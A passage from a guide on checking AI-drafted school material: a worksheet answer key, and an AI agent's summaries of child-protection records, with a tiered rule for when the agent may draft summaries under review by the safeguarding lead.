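Asking the family to check the summary is a poor main safeguard in child protection. A parent who sees it may be the person the child is afraid of, and the child may be too frightened or too young to object. People in the UK have a right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected, but organisations can legally withhold some information if sharing it could cause serious harm. The lead should decide with the data protection officer what to share. She can often check a fact with the child without showing anyone the document, for example by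 asking Callum what he had for dinner last night and whether his tooth still hurts.

### A rule for each case

The teacher's review is the right safeguard for the worksheet if she could write the answer key herself. If she couldn't, she should use a published worksheet or ask a specialist to check this one. An automatic check of the arithmetic is easy to add, and pupils should know how to report a mistake.

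For the safeguarding summary, the school should work down this list and stop at the first line that applies.

1. The lead can't open all the records, or doesn't have time to read them. The agent does not summarise pupils' files.
2. Nobody has tested the agent and the lead together, or the test shows more serious errors getting through than the governors allow. The agent may find records and print them in full, and the lead writes the summary.
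3. The test is within the limit. The agent may draft summaries, the lead does a source check on every one, and an outside expert re-checks a sample each term. If the supplier changes the model or anyone changes the search, the school goes back to line 2.
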